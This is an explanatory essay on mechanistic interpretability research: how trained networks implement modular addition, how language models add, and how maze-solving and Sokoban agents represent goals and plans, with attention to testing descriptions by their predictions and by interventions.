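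Zhong and colleagues tested the two conflicting formulas by removing circles. With only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

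They also compared the formulas with the constant-attention network's scores for every input and answer. The Pizza accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock for 75%. The formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), and averaged over all inputs, each accounts for about 8/π², or 81%, of the other's variance, so the Clock's 75% isn't partial support for it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same 81% with artificial data and concludes that explained variance alone doesn't tell the two apart. The results here favour the Pizza only because it accounts for more of the variance than the Clock does.

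### Whether trained networks run the Clock

Zhong and colleagues also devised two summary measures. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's score depends strongly on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in each input. The Pizza uses only the average of the inputs, so its scores should respond to both in the same way. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other.

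Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these networks run different algorithms. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and examined the numbers entering the hidden units just after attention. If attention had added the angles, these numbers should trace out a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The units were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which had been taken to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

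This is strong evidence against the claim that attention does all the multiplying, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. The two kinds still differ significantly on both of the older measures, most of all in gradient symmetricity, although neither measure classifies every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few hidden units in the networks with ordinary attention respond to the sum of the angles. The first layer of such a network therefore seems to use mostly the Pizza algorithm and, to a small extent, the Clock algorithm.

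Part of the disagreement is about what "the Clock" means. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two points as four separate coordinates. The first layer keeps both angles, and the rest of the network turns them into a point for the sum, exactly as the identities above describe. If the Clock is the procedure "place both numbers on a circle and add their angles", these networks seem to run it. But if the procedure has to take place in attention, they don't, because they have no attention layer.

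The summary measures can't settle this, because the side-by-side networks also have high distance irrelevance. For the same reason, we can't infer much from the values between 0.976 and 0.990 that *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports for its own networks, which were trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. These values are evidence against the Pizza, but they don't show where or how the networks combine the angles.

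### A description in terms of remainders

Even if some networks multiply and others average, a more abstract algorithm might describe both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, we can identify any whole number from 0 to n − 1 by its remainders when divided by those factors.

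For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, we can add 40 and 61 modulo 91 using only their remainders on division by 7 and by 13. On division by 7, both numbers leave 5, and 5 + 5 is 10, which leaves 3. On division by 13, they leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10, so the answer is 10.

The theorem doesn't help with 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with waves. Suppose a unit's response to a number t is cos(2πft/n), which repeats every n/f numbers. With n = 66 and f = 11, it repeats every 6 numbers, so the unit responds equally to numbers with the same remainder on division by 6, such as 0, 6 and 12. With n = 67 and the same f, it repeats every 6.09 numbers. The responses to 0, 6 and 12 are then 1, 0.996 and 0.982, so the unit still groups them, but only approximately. McCracken and colleagues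 call such a group an approximate coset.

In their algorithm, the network uses several frequencies. For each frequency, some units respond when the answer is in a particular approximate group, and they raise the scores of the numbers in that group. The correct answer gets the highest total because it is in every group whose units respond. This is an approximate version of finding the number that is in both lists.

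The description makes a quantitative prediction. Suppose the score for c is the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over m frequencies chosen at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

> m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance (ρ = 0.9) of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1), the formula gives 5 frequencies when n = 59, 7 when n = 590 and 9 when n = 5,900. This number grows with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of frequencies that trained networks learned, whether they used constant attention, ordinary attention or no attention, and whether n was prime or composite. The prediction doesn't cover networks with one hidden layer and no trainable placement of the input numbers. These learn every available frequency, about n/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues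 don't know why the other networks learn so many fewer.

They also replaced the hidden units' activations with fitted waves. In networks without attention, simple waves in a and b were enough to keep accuracy at 100%, even with four layers. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b.

All this supports the claim that these networks add up waves of a few frequencies. It is weaker evidence that they use remainders. An approximate group is by definition a set of numbers near the peaks of a wave, so any unit that follows a wave responds to an approximate group, a point made in the proof. The formula for m also doesn't involve remainders, and would hold for any network that adds up waves with random frequencies. The best evidence for the remainder theorem comes from n = 66, where exact groups exist and the networks learned the matching frequencies more often than others.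 But they often learned only one matching frequency alongside several inexact ones.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar sum of waves as a majority vote, in which each unit favours several answers and the units together single out the right one. This is consistent with the remainder account, in which each unit also narrows down the answer and the total identifies it.

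McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, one built with a linked list and one with a queue. The comparison is fair if we ask only what the versions have in common. The abstract algorithm leaves out which frequencies a network uses and whether it multiplies coordinates or averages them, so it also leaves out the factor that depends on a − b. We can use it to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger dial. But we need the Pizza formula to predict that a single-circle network will fail on 1 and 7 and succeed on 4 and 4. So the Clock and the Pizza conflict with each other, while each differs from the remainder account only in level. McCracken and colleagues place the shared algorithm at Marr's computational level, but it is a recipe for combining waves, which seems to belong at the algorithmic level.

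A similar dispute concerns networks that combine the elements of a group, such as the ways of reordering five objects, which are combined by doing one reordering after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock by proposing that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found that they sorted the elements into cosets, the exact version of the groupings described above. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for a fuller description that covers both findings, and tested it by using it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. This test is demanding because a description that leaves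 out too much gives no useful bound. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that all such networks use exact or approximate cosets, but they didn't test groups between the two extremes of dials and reorderings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that the offset of a unit's outgoing wave equals the sum of the offsets of its incoming waves, which fits McCracken and colleagues' account of dials.

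### Comparing networks without stating their algorithms

In these disputes, researchers first described each network and then argued about whether the descriptions were equivalent. Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead defines when two networks share an interpretation without requiring anyone to describe that interpretation. Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm stated at a chosen level of abstraction, and they argue that no useful notion of equivalence is possible without choosing a level.

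By their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Real networks rarely match exactly, so they also define a distance. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of networks that implement the two interpretations. For each network in either set, find the distance to the nearest network in the other set, then take the largest of these distances:

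> d(I₁, I₂) = the larger of max over x in I₁ of d(x, I₂) and max over y in I₂ of d(y, I₁).

If the result is less than ε, the interpretations are equivalent up to ε. (Strictly, the maxima are least upper bounds, since the sets may be infinite.)

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They start with two networks and look for parts of each that have no effect on how it does the task. By removing or changing such parts, they obtain variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. They then measure how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse. If the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, they count 1, and otherwise 0. They make the same comparison starting from the second network. After n rounds with a total count of s, the score,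 called congruity, is

> 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose we run ten rounds, which gives twenty comparisons. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 20 and the congruity is 0. If this happens only half the time, s is 10 and the congruity is 1, because the activations don't show which network a variant came from.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

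The next test had language models name the recipient of a gift, as in the example of Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Congruity was high even between Pythia models of very different sizes, so researchers might be able to study a small model and apply the result to a large one. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for unexplained reasons.

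Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 over all words and punctuation marks. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

None of these tests involved addition, but the definition helps with the Clock and the Pizza. Neither is equivalent to the remainder account, because a network that averages implements the remainder account without implementing the Clock. Two interpretations differ only in level when every network that implements one also implements the other, and they conflict when no network implements both. This assumes that we have restricted the labelling schemes, since with arbitrary alignment maps almost every network that implements one interpretation would also implement the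 other.

The estimate of congruity also depends on choices that an algorithm's description may leave open. In the side-by-side networks, the midpoint is a linear function of the four coordinates, but we can't recover those four coordinates from the midpoint's two. A measure that requires linear functions in both directions would therefore tend to separate these networks from the Pizza networks, even though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both as versions of the same solution. The choice of variants matters too. If we produced them by changing a network's frequencies, treating the frequencies as irrelevant, we would be testing for a more abstract interpretation than if we kept the frequencies fixed.

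### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Three accounts from 2024 and 2025 describe the method they learn in very different terms.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-J, another open model of about that size. They concluded that these models do arithmetic using a large collection of heuristics. For example, a single unit might respond whenever the sum falls within a certain range and raise the scores of all answers in that range. No unit computes the sum, but more units raise the score of the right answer than of any other.

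In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, the same Pythia model and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. *"Close enough?"* (2026) summarises their finding as the models constructing the helix for a + b by manipulating those for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified this procedure with the Clock.

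*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out from 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95.

The last two accounts may be closer than they sound. Among any ten consecutive numbers, exactly one ends in 5, so an estimate that narrows the sum to ten numbers is enough once we know the last digit. Waves can do the same job. Suppose a model gives every answer c the score

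> cos(2π(95 − c)/10) + cos(2π(95 − c)/100).

The first wave repeats every ten numbers and gives higher scores to answers that end in 5. The second repeats every hundred and gives higher scores to answers near 95. When the two scores are added, the correct answer, 95, gets 2, while 94 and 85 each get 1.81, 94 because its last digit is wrong and 85 because it is too small. This calculation can be described as two paths or as a pair of circles, so the two descriptions are compatible, but that doesn't show that Claude uses waves.

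The heuristic and helix accounts could also both be true. A unit that follows a wave with a period of ten responds to sums with similar last digits, which can be described as a heuristic. The accounts conflict only if "heuristics" means that the units have no common organisation. Differences between the models can't explain that conflict, because both studies included GPT-J and the same Pythia model.

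*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides evidence about how single units and waves are related, though only for the same Llama 3.1 model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked the model questions such as what month is six months after August. Llama represents the months around a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

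These two descriptions conflict because 9 and 21 are the same on a dial of twelve but different as ordinary numbers. The researchers used interchange interventions to move part of Llama's activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. If the months question amounted to 6 + 8, Llama tended to output 14. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September. The interventions gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. When Llama had answered the original question wrongly, the intervention often showed that it had found the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

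The 60% includes cases in which Llama's answer was exactly 100 too large, for example 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in these questions, because the sums are always small. The waves they found fit this explanation, because the periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

They also traced the addition to 28 units in a single layer, about 0.2% of that layer's units. The units fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for a wave with a particular period. For this model, a list of specialised units and a set of circles seem to describe the same mechanism at two levels. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times as large as normal to steer the answers by changing them, so later layers may also use something other than these waves.

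*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses the same result and objects to speaking of "the addition circuit" in the singular. Each part of the circuit leaves the answer ambiguous on its own, but together the parts determine it. Whether to use the singular is mostly a question about counting, like Frege's cards and deck. We predict the same result from removing the wave with a period of ten whether we speak of one algorithm or several parallel ones.

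It is harder to tell whether Llama or Claude adds last digits by rotation or by looking them up, because a table of a hundred digit pairs and a rotation in steps of 36 degrees give the same last digit for all whole numbers. To distinguish them, we could set the activations that represent a 6 to a point halfway between 6 and 7. If the model rotates, the point for the sum should also move by half a step. A table has no entry for 6.5, so we would have no reason to expect that shift if the model uses one. Feucht and colleagues steered the sum after the model had computed it, which doesn't show which method the model used.

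Finding the waves doesn't show which algorithm a model uses either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many language models represent numbers with similar waves but can differ in how those representations are organised for use. In models trained from scratch to add numbers that each fit into one token, the unit of text a model processes, several strategies were possible, and which representation appeared depended partly on chance and on the training procedure. Two models can therefore both represent numbers on circles and add them differently. Similarly, Llama represents months on a circle but doesn't use that circle to count forward from August.

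Longer numbers may also require steps that two-digit sums don't. According to *"Close enough?"*, Wen and colleagues found that a model's mistakes in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes its internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. This finding may be compatible with the test in which Llama could still add two-digit numbers after researchers had removed its supposed carry variable. Some models represent a number of up to three digits as a single token, so they could find a two-digit sum without passing a carry from one token to the next. A claim about how a model adds should therefore specify the length of the numbers as well as the model.

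## Networks that find routes, and whether the named algorithm predicts new behaviour

The robot at the crate was invented, but researchers have trained real networks to find routes through mazes and solve puzzles. Several descriptions of such a network can fit everything it did in training. Researchers have distinguished between these descriptions by testing networks on new mazes and harder puzzles, and by changing their activations.

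### The cheese and the corner

Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding good results, without showing it the right moves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger. The training mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" therefore predicted the same path in every training maze, and adding more mazes of that kind could not have distinguished them.

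When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. This made the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agents still relied on it unless the region was quite large.

In another version, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" had fitted the training perfectly, but only the first predicted this result.

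In a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end. This behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". Further experiments favoured "go right", though Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may also fit what they observed. Training agents with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of the levels made them much more likely to go for the coin.

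The researchers, who included Orseau, used Orseau's comparison between agents and devices to define when a system pursues the wrong goal. It does so when it earns little reward on new levels but the comparison still classifies it as an agent rather than a device. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it can't be used to determine whether anything inside the network represents the cheese.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

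Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the corner. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of this network.

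"Go to the cheese" is also an incomplete description. The researchers used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the parting square to the cheese, and the path length from the parting square to the cheese. These predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese was right in 71.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for path length, so cheese on the other side of a wall can attract the agent because it is close in a straight line.

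About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond to positions in the maze. By inspecting these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. This suggests a labelling scheme in which the position of the activity stands for the position of the cheese.

They tested it with interchange interventions, replacing the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most probable move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We wouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because two cheese positions can require the same move and the network sometimes ignores the cheese anyway. But the second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's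 position, so they must also carry something else.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set it to 5.5, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the upper right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

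The researchers also computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. The result fits better if the difference represents the presence of cheese, since adding it would then only repeat information the network already has.

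These experiments support the claim that the network has a variable for the cheese's position, but they provide little evidence about how it finds a route there. Each maze has exactly one shortest path between any two squares, so if we know where the agent is going and assume it makes no detours, we can predict its path without knowing what procedure it uses.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a better test of how a network finds a route. The player walks around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and others introduced a network that plays such games without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. But it solves more levels if it gets extra steps to process the board before its first move, which suggested that it plans.

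In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in a network of this type. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. The researchers proposed two variables for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either variable is "never" if the agent won't do this again. If the agent is going to push a box right, right again and then up, the second variable is "right", "right" and "up" for the three squares the box leaves.

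These labels describe what the agent will do, so the researchers could assign them only after a level was over. They recorded 3,000 levels, labelled every square, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations. A probe given only the 32 activations at a square in one layer did far better on other levels than a probe given the board around that square. This indicates that the network, rather than the probe, computed most of the information about future moves.

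The predicted directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route sometimes changed when it turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a route from both ends.

To find out whether the network uses these variables, they built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. Each probe has a vector w for each direction, and they added the vector to the activations g at a square:

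> g′ = g + w.

The researchers added a vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for a direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

They designed these levels by hand for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to ordinary ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used hard levels from a standard collection and made a more precise change. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's vector for a direction, the probe's reading is h·p. They raised the reading to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change:

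> h′ = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h·p).

For example, if the reading is 12 and α is 30, the formula adds just enough of p to make the reading 30. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. The table below compares how well probes predicted four variables with how often changing a variable changed the agent's behaviour to match. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

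| Variable | F1 score of the prediction | Success of the change, on average | Success in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the last column, the change counts as a success if it worked for any of the alternative directions without getting a box obviously stuck. The average was lower because, despite the change, the network often did not push a box into a position from which it could never reach a target.

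### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network's plan is visible in its channels. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and counted 59 as path channels because they represented such moves. They could find no clear meaning for 21 of the others.

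They first checked this division by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while leaving each channel able to respond to the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference isn't just due to there being more path channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen ones still caused a drop of 41.3%.

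The researchers then read the procedure from the weights. The network starts a route by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. The weights from a "right" channel to itself pass activation to the next square, so the route grows one step at a time. Other weights let it turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes it. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They found the same main parts of the procedure in four other networks they had trained separately.

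### How far "it searches for a path" predicts

On its own, the claim that a network searches for a path predicts that it will solve new levels and that more time will help. It doesn't predict individual moves, because many levels have more than one solution. To predict those, we need the plan variables. On hard levels from outside the network's training set, the probe for box directions correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

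The prediction about time also holds. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the network six extra processing steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that its plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. But the time the network needed on a level didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on it. This is consistent with the network searching, but we would expect a correlation if it ran A*.

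Predictions about larger boards are less successful. The network's final stage accepts only boards of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, so the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next move. They then tried levels collected from other sources:

| Size of the level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
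| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Some of these failures probably come from the replacement, which chose the same move as the original stage only about 78% of the time on new levels of the usual size. Larger levels may also be harder in other ways. The researchers also ran a simpler test that avoids this second problem, using levels made of one long zigzag corridor, which offers no choices and should be easy for any search procedure. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra time it had.

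If a route consists of activation passed from square to square, as the description of the path channels suggests, a long route may fade before it is complete. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. One could predict how to extend the network's range from the detailed description, but not from "it searches for a path".

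The two descriptions also give different reasons for the network's preference for short routes. A procedure that compares lengths would choose the shorter of two routes because it is shorter. This network's activations don't record length, and it usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. "It looks for the shortest path" therefore describes the network's behaviour well on ordinary levels but predicts the wrong route here.

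Whether the network searches depends partly on what we mean by "search". The 2024 paper counted a procedure as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. The later discovery that routes compete removes part of the reason for this conclusion. But the strength of a route only loosely measures its value, because it ignores the route's length even though every step reduces the reward. Two people could agree on every detail of the path channels and expect the same moves from the network, yet disagree about whether to call what it does search.

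### When an implementation explains

Geiger and colleagues accept almost any causal match as an implementation, but they use prediction to decide which implementations explain a system's success. A task is rarely a fixed list of inputs, and we usually want to know how a system will handle new ones and what it will do after further learning. They conclude that an algorithm explains the system's success well if it helps us predict its behaviour in these cases.

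Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces stand in the same relation. Suppose we explain this ability by the equality algorithm, which judges whether the items in each pair are the same and then compares the two judgements. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails, the variable for the second pair represented at most whether two faces are the same.

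This test doesn't distinguish the equality algorithm from the circuit in the section on causal abstraction that works out the whole answer in one step. That circuit would also succeed if the arrows entered it in place of the faces. The two agree on every original input, but they differ in how much more a child would have to learn to use a new kind of comparison. Suppose the child learns to hear whether two tones match. If the child runs the equality algorithm, this judgement only has to reach the variable for the second pair, and the rest works as before. The one-step circuit has no variable that could receive the judgement, so a child who used it would have to learn the task again.

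Such predictions require a new input to set the same internal variable as the old inputs. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the labels are foreign to the way the system works, and more likely if they are native to it. Our alignment map for sixteen inputs, for instance, has no entry for an arrow. Geiger and colleagues think the need for native labels partly justifies using linear maps.

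"Native" is a vague word, and it would be circular to call labels native just because they predict well. In the Sokoban network, researchers can check the labels against the weights before they test any prediction about behaviour. The weights from a "right" channel pass activation to the square on the right, so the channel functions as a move to the right in the rest of the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a prediction about learning. Early in a level, their network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They suspected that training had favoured this because the extra steps gave the plan time to improve. Plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable times. If this explanation is right, a network that can wait for a smaller penalty should learn to wait instead. They trained new networks with a waiting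 action and varied the penalty for using it. As the penalty shrank, the networks waited more and circled less, while the total number of steps spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested using causal variables in language models to predict whether their outputs would be correct. The tasks involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. The important cases were inputs that differed systematically from those used to develop the predictors.

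One task that Geiger and colleagues describe is to determine whether a price lies between two others. Changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira doesn't affect the comparison, but it might cause errors in the model's answers, or in a method that predicts the model's success from superficial signs.

Huang and colleagues propose two methods. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model computes the algorithm's key variables on the new input. In the price example, one such variable could be whether the price is above the lower limit. If the model computes this variable and uses it as usual, it is probably handling prices in lira as it handled prices in dollars. Value probing reads the variables' values and uses them to predict whether the output will be correct.

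They compared these methods with predictors that use features of the model whether or not those features cause its output. The measure was the AUC-ROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct output higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both causal methods scored highly on familiar kinds of input and beat the alternatives on the altered tasks.

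We would expect this if causal variables are a better guide to new cases than mere correlations. However, the experiments predict only whether an answer will be right, not what it will be. If we know that a model doesn't apply the algorithm to prices in lira, we still don't know what it does instead. The experiments also compare causal features with non-causal ones, so they support using causal variables in general, but they don't favour one algorithm over another when both have causal variables in the model.

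### Accounts that predict equally well

Prediction can't single out a labelling scheme if another scheme predicts equally well. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" predicted behaviour equally well throughout training, but they made different predictions in a new maze. Researchers can also change a network's activations, so they can often distinguish even schemes that agree about every input.

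The probes and the path channels both let us read where the network will move a box. Changing either usually redirected the box, with success rates of 82.5% for the probe and 86.3% for the channels. For the agent's own steps, the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probe's scores are the same as in the 2024 table, which came from hard levels, so differences between the levels may account for part of the gap.

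Some schemes will make the same predictions about every input, every intervention and all further learning. They then differ in the same way as the AND and OR readings of the two-voltage gate, and we lose nothing by choosing the more convenient one. Other schemes make different predictions only about experiments that nobody has done or has the resources to do. In that case we don't yet know which scheme is right, but that isn't evidence that both are.

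### Good predictors that describe the wrong mechanism

A description can also predict a network's behaviour well without describing how the network produces it. The three distances in the maze predicted where the mouse would go in 82.4% of cases, but that does not show that the network computes a weighted sum of three distances. The Sokoban probe for the agent's direction had an F1 score of 72.3, but changing what the probe read rarely changed the agent's direction.

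A claim about an algorithm also has to predict the results of interventions, which the probe fails to do. Passing one such test is not enough, because the false variable for the carried one in Llama passed one, and only further tests, such as removing the variable, exposed it. Someone who says that a network uses a variable should therefore predict what happens both when we change the variable and when we remove it, and the path channels pass both tests.

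A correct label can also score badly. The channels for the agent's steps redirected it only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to their test including moments when the agent was pushing a box, because those channels have no influence then. Before we reject a label for a low score, we have to work out what it predicts in the cases we tested.

As with any scientific claim, no finite set of successful predictions rules out every wrong mechanism. With artificial networks, we can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong one by reading the weights, which are the same for every input, including those we never try. The account of the Sokoban network is still incomplete, because it has no label for 21 channels and erasing the channels outside the plan did some harm.

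### Who chooses the new cases

The researcher decides which new cases to test, and that choice can determine which description the results support. The mouse network will look as if it seeks cheese if we put the cheese just outside the corner region, and as if it seeks the corner if we put the cheese far away. A researcher who tested the Sokoban network only on zigzags of up to 15 by 15 squares would report that it can follow a corridor of any length. If relevance to our interests decides which cases count, testing descriptions by their predictions may seem to bring back the subjectivity it was supposed to remove.

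But once someone has stated the range of cases, they can't choose how well the description predicts within it. The mouse network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that Mini and colleagues selected, regardless of what they had hoped to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims about networks. A claim that doesn't state its range is hard to prove false, because its defender can exclude any case where it fails.

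Some choices of cases are also better than others, whatever our interests. Mazes in which the cheese and the corner lie in different directions can separate the two descriptions in a way that more mazes with the cheese in the corner can't. We can also prefer a description that lets us predict where it will stop holding. "It searches for a path" gives us no reason to expect trouble at 16 squares. If we instead describe activation as having to travel the length of the route, we can expect a limit somewhere and expect stronger connections to move it.
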